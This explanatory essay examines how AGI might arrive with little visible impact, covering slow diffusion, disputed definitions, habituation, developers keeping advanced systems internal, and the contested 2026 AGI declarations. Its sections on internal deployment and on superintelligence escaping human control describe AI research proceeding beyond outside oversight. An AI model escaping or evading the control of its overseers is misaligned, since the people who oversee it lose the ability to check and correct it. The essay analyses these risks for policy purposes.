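# Preparing society for AGI if its arrival is expected to have little visible impact

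## The prediction that AGI will arrive and little will change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Since late 2024, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has predicted that AGI will arrive soon and that most people will at first go on living much as they did before. Researchers and the public have long imagined its arrival as a turning point in history. Altman still expects AGI to change society deeply in the long run, with the gravest dangers coming some time after it arrives. If he is right, governments, employers and households have to prepare for a large change whose beginning they may not notice.

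An AGI could, for example, draft a contract, find the fault in a computer program and learn a new office job about as well as a competent person. But there is no definition that everyone accepts. The New York Times' *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024) describes AGI as a machine that can do "anything the human brain can do", which is a much higher bar than doing most intellectual tasks. Altman told Bloomberg News in January 2025 that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*). He said that OpenAI sorts progress into five levels, and that each level has people who would call it AGI.

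Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society and the economy are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The definition depends on impact rather than ability, so a fairly simple program would qualify if it replaced most office workers within a generation. A brilliant system that was never used outside the laboratory would not. AGI can therefore arrive with little visible effect, but if it became transformative, its effects would soon be visible. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field, such as a system that settles in an afternoon questions on which the leading mathematicians have spent their careers. Preparedness means the capacities, rules and knowledge that a society builds before it needs them, such as a coastal town's storm sirens, shelters and evacuation plan.

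### What Altman has said

Altman gave an early version of the prediction in November 2024 on the investor Harry Stebbings's podcast 20VC. Looking five years ahead, he expected very rapid technical progress and people remarking that "the AGI moment came and went". Society would change "surprisingly little", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. His evidence was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it in writing can't tell it from a human. Altman said that five years earlier, people would have denied that computers would pass. Computers then passed, at least in the loose sense that most people give the test, and little changed.

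Altman draws more from this comparison than it supports. A machine can pass the Turing test just by holding a conversation, but one that meets the definition of AGI can do much of the work that people do at desks, so employers have an obvious reason to use it. The public soon lost interest after the famous test was passed, which is decent evidence about public attention to AGI but weak evidence about how long the economy would take to react.

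A month later, on 4 December 2024, Altman told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at the DealBook Summit in New York that he guessed OpenAI would reach AGI "sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (2024) and a report by the Marketing AI Institute both give those words, while McKay's *OpenAI's Altman* quotes him more loosely as saying "closer than most people think". The full wording matters because Altman is comparing the effect of AGI with what people expect of it. Someone who expects AGI to end work within a year could be very wrong even if a great deal still happens.

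In the same answer, Altman said that many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had raised do not come "at the AGI moment". The world would go on much as before, with faster growth, and a "long continuation" would lead from AGI to superintelligence. McKay understood him to mean that the greater dangers may come during that period. In the Verge report, Heath wrote that Altman expected little economic change in the first couple of years and then perhaps a lot. *The Next Frontier*, Video Highlight's machine-made summary of the recording, gives the same sequence, with inertia delaying a disruption that may then be more intense than people anticipated.

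By January 2025, rumours were spreading on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Sam Altman told his followers to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). He was probably right, but outsiders had little evidence beyond his word.

Altman returned to the prediction in October 2025, in a conversation with Ben Horowitz and Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm a16z, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire* (2025). He said that AGI will come and "go whooshing by", and that the world will not change by "the impossible amount that you would think it should". Horowitz suggested that it would not be the singularity, the imagined point at which technical progress becomes too fast for anyone to follow, and Altman agreed. He said that people and societies are "so much more adaptable than we think" and that the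 path will be "more continuous than we thought". But he also expected "some really strange or scary moments", and said that AI that can do science, his personal equivalent of the Turing test, would be a real change to the world.

A month later, OpenAI put the expectation in writing in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). In software, AI had gone within a few years from doing tasks that take a person seconds to doing tasks that take more than an hour, and OpenAI expected it to do tasks that take days or weeks soon. It estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling about fortyfold a year. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, though it granted that it could be wrong. Yet it predicted that day-to-day life would "still feel surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia. It also conceded that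 the economic transition may be very difficult in some ways and that even the basic socioeconomic contract may have to change. It is hard to see how both can be true of the same people in the same years. Presumably the difficulty comes later or affects only some people, but OpenAI doesn't say which.

Inertia also differs from the adaptability that Altman had praised in October. Inertia delays the effects of AGI, whereas if people adapt quickly, the effects may already be large without anyone finding them remarkable. For example, a translator who loses her trade and finds another has adapted, even though her old trade is gone. Life can feel constant in either case, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much has changed.

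In a December 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Altman now placed AGI in the past, proposing that everyone agree that it "kinda went whooshing by" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*). Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* includes the passage. He said AGI had not changed the world that much, "or it will in the long term", and described a fuzzy period in which some people think it exists. He was proposing how to use the term more than reporting a finding about AI systems. He complained that "we never defined that" and wanted to move the discussion on to superintelligence. He suggested defining superintelligence as a system that does a better job as President of the United States, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory than any person can, even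 a person helped by AI.

His colleague Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, similarly argued in August 2026 that society may already have entered an era of AGI without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). The more emphatic declarations in September 2026 that AGI had arrived did not produce an agreed definition either.

The prediction comes without a definition of AGI, and how bold it is depends on that definition. If AGI means a system that holds a good conversation and solves hard problems in some fields, a quiet arrival is close to certain, because such systems already exist and daily life goes on much as before. If it means a machine that can do anything the brain can do, a firm could give it almost any desk job, and the claim that little would change for years needs a strong argument. Altman has not made that argument at length. He also had a commercial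 interest in how AGI is defined. According to Video Highlight, the DealBook conversation touched on what reaching AGI could mean for one of OpenAI's deals. He may still be right, but this interest makes his announcements poor evidence that AGI has arrived.

Sam Altman's remarks in 2026 were mixed. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected disruption soon after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, but that it had not come. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* quotes him as saying, "The economy just has so much inertia". He recalled that people kept going to Blockbuster, the video rental chain, after Netflix had started mailing DVDs. He admitted that he still works through his own inbox, although OpenAI's tool Codex could do much of that for him. He said that the transition would be "smoother and slower" as a result, that he was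 grateful for this, and that the industry had been "too ambitious on timelines". The Next Web pointed out that he did not name the forecasts he now thinks were wrong.

Barely a month later Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". In November, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported, he warned that it "would be very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. The slow economy and the sobering models are compatible, because what AI systems can do is different from what people do with them. His remark in 2026 that we are now "in the singularity", reported in The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*, fits less well, because he had agreed in October 2025 that the singularity would not come. The source is a newsletter for company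 founders that gives little context, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that his vocabulary changes more than his forecast does.

### What "little impact" can mean

The prediction that AGI will arrive and little will change can mean three things. The weakest version is that little changes at the moment of arrival, so shops open as usual the morning after a laboratory completes the first AGI. A stronger version is that little changes for some years afterwards, and the strongest is that little ever changes.

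Altman clearly holds the modest claim, but he is vaguer about the years that follow. At the DealBook Summit he spoke of the first couple of years. His five-year outlook on 20VC doesn't establish how long the calm would last, since AGI might come early or late in that period. He rejects the idea that little will ever change. According to Recall's *Sam Altman* (2024), another machine-made summary, he told Stebbings that society will change significantly in the long term, though how and when are hard to predict. He made a similar aside about the long term in December 2025. Someone who reads only the headline about "surprisingly little" change can easily think he expects little to change even in the long term.

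If AGI never mattered much, ordinary adjustment would be enough. If it arrived quietly but had large effects within weeks, there would be hardly any time to prepare. An intermediate possibility, which may be called a quiet transition, is that AGI exists for months or years before daily life, public statistics or politics change noticeably. A quiet transition gives a society time to prepare, provided people know they have it. This is an advantage over a sudden transition, in which large effects follow within months, too fast for ordinary lawmaking.

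The systems that worry Altman most would also be getting closer during this calm period. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports his post of 30 November 2026, which called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, because AI systems "vastly beyond our understanding" may also be beyond human control. He wanted the limits to loosen as confidence in safety measures grows. On this view, society would have to make the hard decisions during the uneventful years after AGI, when nothing in most people's lives would be pressing them to decide.

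### Preparing without a recognisable event

Preparation normally depends on an event that everybody can recognise. Firms and governments repaired their computers before a known date, 1 January 2000, and towns evacuate when a storm warning comes. Because people can recognise the event, they know when to act and argue much less about whether to. If Altman's prediction is right, AGI's arrival will not be such an event. Officials who plan to respond "when AGI arrives" may discover that it came some time ago, or may still be unable to agree whether it has come.

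Altman's conversation at a16z shows how easily a policy can depend on an event that is not expected to happen. He said that most regulation probably has a lot of downside, and that only extremely superhuman models deserve very careful safety testing. Horowitz went further and said that rules for a model capable of something like a takeoff should wait until developers have one, or at least come close: "We really do need to wait until we get there". He argued that OpenAI would not produce such a model in the following week, and that American rules written too early would hold back the United States while China went ahead. Altman agreed that falling behind China would be extremely dangerous.

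Waiting is a sensible policy when people can see what they are waiting for. But minutes earlier, a16z's guest had predicted that AGI would arrive with less change than people imagine. If the public and its officials can miss AGI, anyone who favors waiting has to explain why they would notice the next threshold in time. Superintelligence might be far more conspicuous, and the developers might report it promptly. The case for waiting assumes that people would notice in time, but neither man argued for that assumption.

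A society is meaningfully prepared if it can notice the change, act in time and recover from what goes wrong. To notice the change, people outside the AI companies need evidence they can check that shows when AI's abilities or effects have crossed an important threshold. They did not have such evidence when the rumours about OpenAI spread in January 2025. To act in time, institutions must be able to choose a measure and carry it out before the harm becomes hard to undo. Even a well-written law will come too late if it takes three years to pass and the change takes one. Some harm will happen anyway, so people who lose their income must be able to recover, and it must be possible to restore services that break down.

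This test does not require anyone to forecast the date of AGI or settle its definition, both of which have a poor record so far. It is still demanding. A government could publish a strategy, appoint a minister and fund a research institute, and still fail the test because nobody outside the laboratories could see what they had built. It could then only work on recovery, and it would start late.

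## Why the arrival of AGI could go unnoticed

People could fail to notice the arrival of AGI for four reasons. Firms may take years to put it to use, experts may disagree about whether a given system qualifies, the public may quickly get used to each advance, and a developer may keep its best system inside the company. Any one of these could be enough to hide AGI's arrival, and each would stop doing so under different conditions.

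### Slow diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its makers into products, firms and habits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk at the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides diffusion into four stages. First, a model can do something new, such as write computer code. A company then builds a product around the model, such as a code editor that suggests the next lines. Early users learn where the product helps and where it makes mistakes. Finally, organisations rearrange their work around the technology, and laws and norms may also have to change. Narayanan told the publisher O'Reilly that this last step takes the most time.

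A model can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan points out, lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A product that is useful to a law firm has to find the right precedents without inventing any. The firm's partners then have to learn when to trust it, decide who checks its work, and settle what to charge for a contract that now takes an hour instead of a day. A better model helps a lot with finding precedents but hardly helps the partners decide what to charge.

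Progress at each stage also has to be measured differently. Benchmarks measure models, trials measure how much a product helps its users, surveys measure early use, and economic statistics measure reorganised work. Because reorganised work is the last stage, someone who watches only the economic statistics may be seeing the effects of models that are several years old.

Electricity is the usual example of a technology with delayed effects. Inventors had electric motors in the 1880s, but Velikov writes in *AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of the argument of the same name, that factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. They gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building to suit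 the work.

Computers also changed the economy slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. In the slides of a talk with the same title, Jones estimates that electricity and computers changed the economy over fifty years. Yet American income per person grew by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, with no lasting acceleration after electricity, semiconductors or the internet. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. If AI does the same, growth might stay at 2 percent instead of dropping to 1 percent, and the statistics would look normal.

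A calculation with invented numbers shows how a capable technology can have a small effect. Suppose that AI can do tasks that make up 40 percent of a firm's costs. The firm uses AI for 20 percent of those tasks and saves 30 percent of the cost each time. Its total costs fall by

0.40 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.024, or 2.4 percent.

If the firm takes five years to get that far, it saves about 0.5 percent a year, which a rise in rents or energy prices could easily hide. If it used AI for every task that AI could do, its costs would fall by 0.40 × 1.00 × 0.30, or 12 percent. The firm could therefore gain the remaining four fifths of the possible saving by using AI more, even if the technology never improved again.

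Now suppose AGI arrives and AI can suddenly do tasks that make up 80 percent of costs. On the first day, the firm still uses AI only for what it did before, which is now 10 percent of what AI could do. The saving is 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 2.4 percent again, so the firm's accounts look the same as they did the day before, even though the number of tasks AI can do has doubled.

Jones and his co-author Christopher Tonetti call the steps that hold back the rest "weak links". A firm has to complete many tasks to make anything, and failure at one can spoil the result. Jones's examples include the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that every maker of advanced chips needs. In the invented firm, if AI did its 40 percent of the work for free, the other 60 percent of the costs would remain, and making AI a thousand times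 better at the same work would save nothing more. As AI's tasks become cheaper, the tasks that people still do make up a larger share of the costs, and the speed of the whole process depends on them.

The same reasoning explains what happened to radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the fact that radiologists do more than read scans. If a machine does 75 percent of the tasks in a job, the person who does the rest can even earn more, because the remaining work has become the scarce part.

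Jones and Tonetti also put weak links into a model of the whole economy. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026) reports their estimate that automation accounts for about half of past growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites their simulation of the future, in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. That is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year from 2026 to 2040. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) likewise concludes from Jones's essay that AI will have a modest effect on growth for at least a decade or two, although the essay accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

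All this depends on some links staying slow. Jones expects that once machines have taken over nearly all of them, automation and new ideas will feed each other, and growth could then explode. The fastest scenario Jones considers has growth of 13 percent a year by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 percent by then, because it expects automation to come earlier. People in a country used to 2 percent growth would notice either rate.

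AGI could also shorten the last stage by doing the reorganising itself. It could redesign the law firm's procedures, train the staff and draft the new contracts with clients. Or new firms built around AI could undercut the old ones, which would then have to change quickly or close. If the invented firm went from using AI for 20 percent of the possible tasks to all of them within a year, its costs would fall by a further 9.6 percent of the original total. A change of that size across a whole economy would show up quickly.

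### How fast firms are changing

The AI Futures Project, which published the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of diffusion. It was replying to Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who had pointed out that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people. The reply notes that a hospital buying a tool for predicting sepsis needs meetings, a budget, IT specialists and training, but a doctor can get a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan just by typing the plan in. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

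Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight, but that doesn't determine how many will use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but that included dictation. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

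The AI Futures Project doesn't accept hours of use as a measure of impact either. It notes that Amazon changed shopping even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it, and that a government official could draw up a tariff policy in a single session with a chatbot. These examples limit what low usage figures can prove. But taking bad advice in one session doesn't reorganise a ministry, and the economic effects in the diffusion argument depend on that kind of reorganisation.

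Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of ordinary firms. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 percent of Americans now say they use generative AI, but use inside companies is still narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of American firms between November 2025 and January 2026, found that 57 percent of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer functions, such as marketing or IT, and two thirds used it to help people with their tasks. This pattern is typical of early use, before firms have reorganised much work around a technology.

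The Harvard Business School AI Institute and Microsoft brought together leaders from a dozen global organisations to discuss the difficulty of turning a successful local trial into the standard way of working across a company, as the Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* describes it. These discussions are weak evidence of how common the problem is, since the organisers convened them to address it. In a survey reported in Allwork.Space's *AI is changing work more slowly than leaders expected* (2026), 89 percent of executives said AI had no effect on productivity over the past three years.

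Executives may not know how much their workers use AI. Those in the survey used it for only about an hour and a half a week themselves, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it. This supports the AI Futures Project's claim that people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. It also makes the change harder to see, because an employee who finishes a report in half the time may go home early without telling anyone, leaving both the employer and statisticians unaware of the time saved.

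The AI Futures Project's scenario depends much more on early adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces than on adoption by ordinary firms. AI companies matter most. They face little regulation, their staff know the technology better than anyone, and they can use a new model as soon as it works. The group expects that within two to ten years they will reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. The resulting systems could help remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because many obstacles lie outside the AI systems and can't be removed by better technical design. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

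AI may spread quickly inside AI companies even while it spreads slowly at banks and hospitals. Anthropic's report that its staff became four times as productive on average with its model Mythos Preview fits this view, according to the figure cited in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). This is the company's own figure, and faster engineers do not necessarily mean faster research, since experiments also need computers and time. If AI does spread this unevenly, the AI Futures Project could be right about the speed of progress, and most people would still see little until the effects spread beyond AI companies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first without making it a normal technology.

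### No agreed threshold

Even someone with full access to the laboratories might be unable to say when AGI had arrived. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, because an explosion shows that a bomb works. The bomb also had immediate effects, helping to end the Second World War and changing world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of ability clearly marks the arrival of AGI, and that its effects will come only as the technology spreads.

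Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use other tools while working through a problem. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, called o3 a "jagged" AGI, meaning very strong at some tasks and weak at others. Other people saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people were thinking of different kinds of work. A model that gathers and summarises information well may look like AGI to a researcher. It looked much less impressive to someone who wanted an assistant to book a trip, because no useful product of that kind existed yet.

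Such a disagreement is hard to settle by testing. For example, language models are mediocre chess players at best, but one with internet access could download a chess program and beat any human. Whether that model counts as good at chess depends on whether the test allows tools. Both kinds of test are reasonable, and anyone defining AGI has to choose one.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by what they measure, and find a serious flaw in each type. Some definitions measure AI's impact on the world, such as OpenAI's from 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that met this definition would matter, but laboratory tests can't show whether a system meets it. For example, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. Officials who use such a definition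 would learn that AGI had arrived only after AI had spread through the economy.

Some definitions of AGI depend on how a system works internally, for example whether it understands causes, can plan and can learn new skills as people do. Researchers can't easily observe any of this, so they test behaviour instead, but engineers keep building systems that pass the tests without working in the humanlike way the tests were supposed to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI could transform society long before it becomes humanlike in every respect, so this type of definition could place AGI's arrival too late.

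The most common definitions of AGI are based on behaviour in controlled settings, usually benchmark scores. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has a question about parity between human and machine intelligence that depends on exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science. Such a definition gives a clear result on a particular day, but developers can train a system to do well on the exam without making it useful for much else. A true announcement that AI had passed could therefore be unimportant.

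Whether AGI can arrive quietly depends on how it is defined, as it did with Altman's prediction. If AGI is defined by its impact, the technology could exist for years before it qualified as AGI. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AGI is here.

But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that a declaration of AGI has no implications for policy. A vague boundary can still be useful. People mature gradually, but countries still set a voting age and can tell who has reached it. Governments could likewise choose a measurable level of AI ability, which would not have to be the true definition of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They think early warning systems for recursive self-improvement are important, and they plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into a system that warns when AI crosses thresholds needed for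 large effects.

Agreement could also come without anyone planning it if AI's abilities rose quickly. A system could pass all the leading tests of behaviour within a few months and start doing most kinds of office work soon after. People would still argue about what it understood, but few would care. If abilities rose slowly, a system might meet one definition of AGI in one year and another several years later, with an argument each time. The lack of a threshold therefore makes a gradual arrival much easier to miss than an abrupt one.

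### Habituation

People may also stop noticing advances because they get used to them. Before a machine can do a task, the task seems to require a mind like ours. Once a machine does it, often by a method nobody expected, people learn that it required less than they had supposed. They then choose a harder test, and the old ability becomes an ordinary feature of software.

The Turing test, Altman's own example, is the clearest case. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that passing it did not show that a machine had humanlike internals, so people had good reason to be less impressed than they had expected and to raise the standard. But if people raise the standard many times, with good reason each time, AI may end up with most of the abilities that once defined the goal without anyone ever thinking that something decisive had happened.

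There is also evidence against habituation. In a guide to their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI adoption "feels like a tsunami" in a way that personal computers and the internet never did. When people first heard of the internet, many could not afford a computer, and they had years to get used to it at work or at a friend's house. New AI abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Even people who nearly always decide not to will feel that a lot is happening.

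People may pay close attention to the newest AI model while forgetting how much has changed since the models of three years earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a bias of this kind, in which the change people are living through seems larger than the ones they have already adapted to. Someone who compares each model only with the previous one will see a series of small steps, none of which will look like the arrival of AGI.

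People need time to get used to change, and very fast progress may not leave them enough. The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress will be continuous, but points out that something continuous can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. People probably also get used to a convenience more easily than to a loss. Office workers may stop marvelling within a month at software that writes their reports, but employees who lose their jobs to it will remember when it came.

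The case for habituation is weaker than the case for slow diffusion. It relies largely on one famous test and on people's impressions, whereas economists can measure how slowly firms adopted electricity. Habituation explains why the public might barely react to AGI, but a government that recorded what AI could do each year would not have to rely on people being surprised.

### Systems that stay inside the company

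AGI may also go unnoticed because people outside the company that built it have no chance to see it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the most advanced systems will do their first work inside the companies that build them.

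Companies already hold systems back for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine, a system that imitates voices, in late 2022 but made it publicly available only in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These delays do not prove that the companies wanted to deceive anyone. Stix and colleagues describe OpenAI's handling of Voice Engine as cautious and commendable, since the company used the time to work on safeguards.

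Companies would have more reason to delay releasing a system the more capable it was. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, and a system that could do their work might be worth more to the company as an internal tool than as a product. Releasing it would also let competitors use it to improve their own systems. The company Safe Superintelligence has said that its one product will be a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that the public will probably never get any of its earlier systems, including ones that people might regard as AGI.

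Public release creates evidence about an AI system that its developer doesn't control. Users report problems, researchers run tests, journalists investigate and competitors look for weaknesses (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). A system used only by staff produces none of this evidence, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to tell them. An internal system may also have no launch date. Customers need stable versions, but a company can keep adjusting an internal system, connecting it to other systems and training it on new data, so even the staff might struggle to say which day it became AGI.

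The gap between what the company has and what the public knows could also grow. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency triples each year, so that after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 3 to the power *t*. They then imagine that AI does much of the research and efficiency grows ninefold a year instead. A year's worth of the old progress now takes the time *t* for which

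9<sup>*t*</sup> = 3, so *t* = ½.

If a company's yearly efficiency gains rose from threefold to ninefold, it would do in six months what used to take a year. If it kept each new system to itself for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, its private lead in efficiency would grow from a factor of about 1.7 to 3. The company would be hiding more progress without having become more secretive. The ninefold rate is an assumption, and Stix and colleagues offer the calculation only as an aid to intuition.

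Stix and colleagues point out that if such progress came almost entirely from better software, the company would not need much new hardware. Outsiders would then not see the new data centres and rising electricity use that might otherwise reveal it.

More recently, concealment has often been partial. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely inside the company late in its development, but before releasing the model it also published detailed benchmark results and told the public about a large jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. But Anthropic decided what to disclose and when, and another company might have disclosed less.

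A company can also make a system public but hide some of what it does. Charnock and colleagues therefore count a model as internally deployed if the developer gives it sensitive work such as AI research, even when customers can use it too. Anyone might be able to buy access to the model and ask it for a recipe, while only the company knew that it was also designing its successor.

AGI would be hard to keep secret for long. Companies need revenue, and investors want products. Employees change jobs and talk to journalists, and governments can require reports on internal use, though the laws have gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor add that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI technology, mostly in private companies, and that knowledge spreads quickly between countries. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind the leading American ones. One company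 is therefore unlikely to keep AGI to itself for a decade, but it might manage six months. If AI sped up research as much as Stix and colleagues imagine, the company would make a year's ordinary progress in that time.

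## What could show that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Before that, he had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said only that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the era had begun. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

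Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra. It was the third time he had declared AGI, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that test in September. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did have one, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

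Academics objected too. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition was stable enough to judge the claim by. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify and had to supervise it for three hours. GPT-5.6 is an earlier model, so his experience is weak evidence about Astra.

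Investors reacted the following Tuesday, after a holiday weekend. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 percent, and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2 percent. Nvidia's fell 2 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, noted that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained. Investors seem to have been reacting more to which laboratory is ahead than to AGI.

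AI's abilities kept growing during the autumn without settling whether AGI had arrived. Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had begun the year mostly less smart than the smartest scientist and was now "mostly smarter", according to Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. In November Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. If the proof holds, it is an astonishing result. A week later, in *AI #197*, he judged that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and he still mostly used an older model.

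Two of the best-placed people in the industry have therefore already announced AGI's arrival, but the announcement gave no guidance on what to do. Anyone who wants to know whether AGI has arrived needs other evidence. The four main candidates are tests of ability, interest rates, statistics on work and output, and developers' measurements of their own research.

### Tests of ability

Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan. About 500 members of the public tried them, and people can solve every game. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and the games test a small part of that ability.

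ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own features. A harness is the software around a model that controls what information the model keeps and which tools it can use. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. With the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software compressed long conversations so that Astra could keep using earlier work. Testing cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and about $19,000 with the other.

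Both scores are valid. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so its score is the better guide to how fast models are improving. The other score shows what a customer could get out of Astra today. Many reports mixed the two, comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's previous model scored on the standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still a very large jump for one generation.

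Software can also bring out abilities that nobody knew a model had. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the older model tripled its score after engineers changed two settings. With a harness built by Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. An official who read only the standard scores would have thought both models were far from solving these games. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right software yet.

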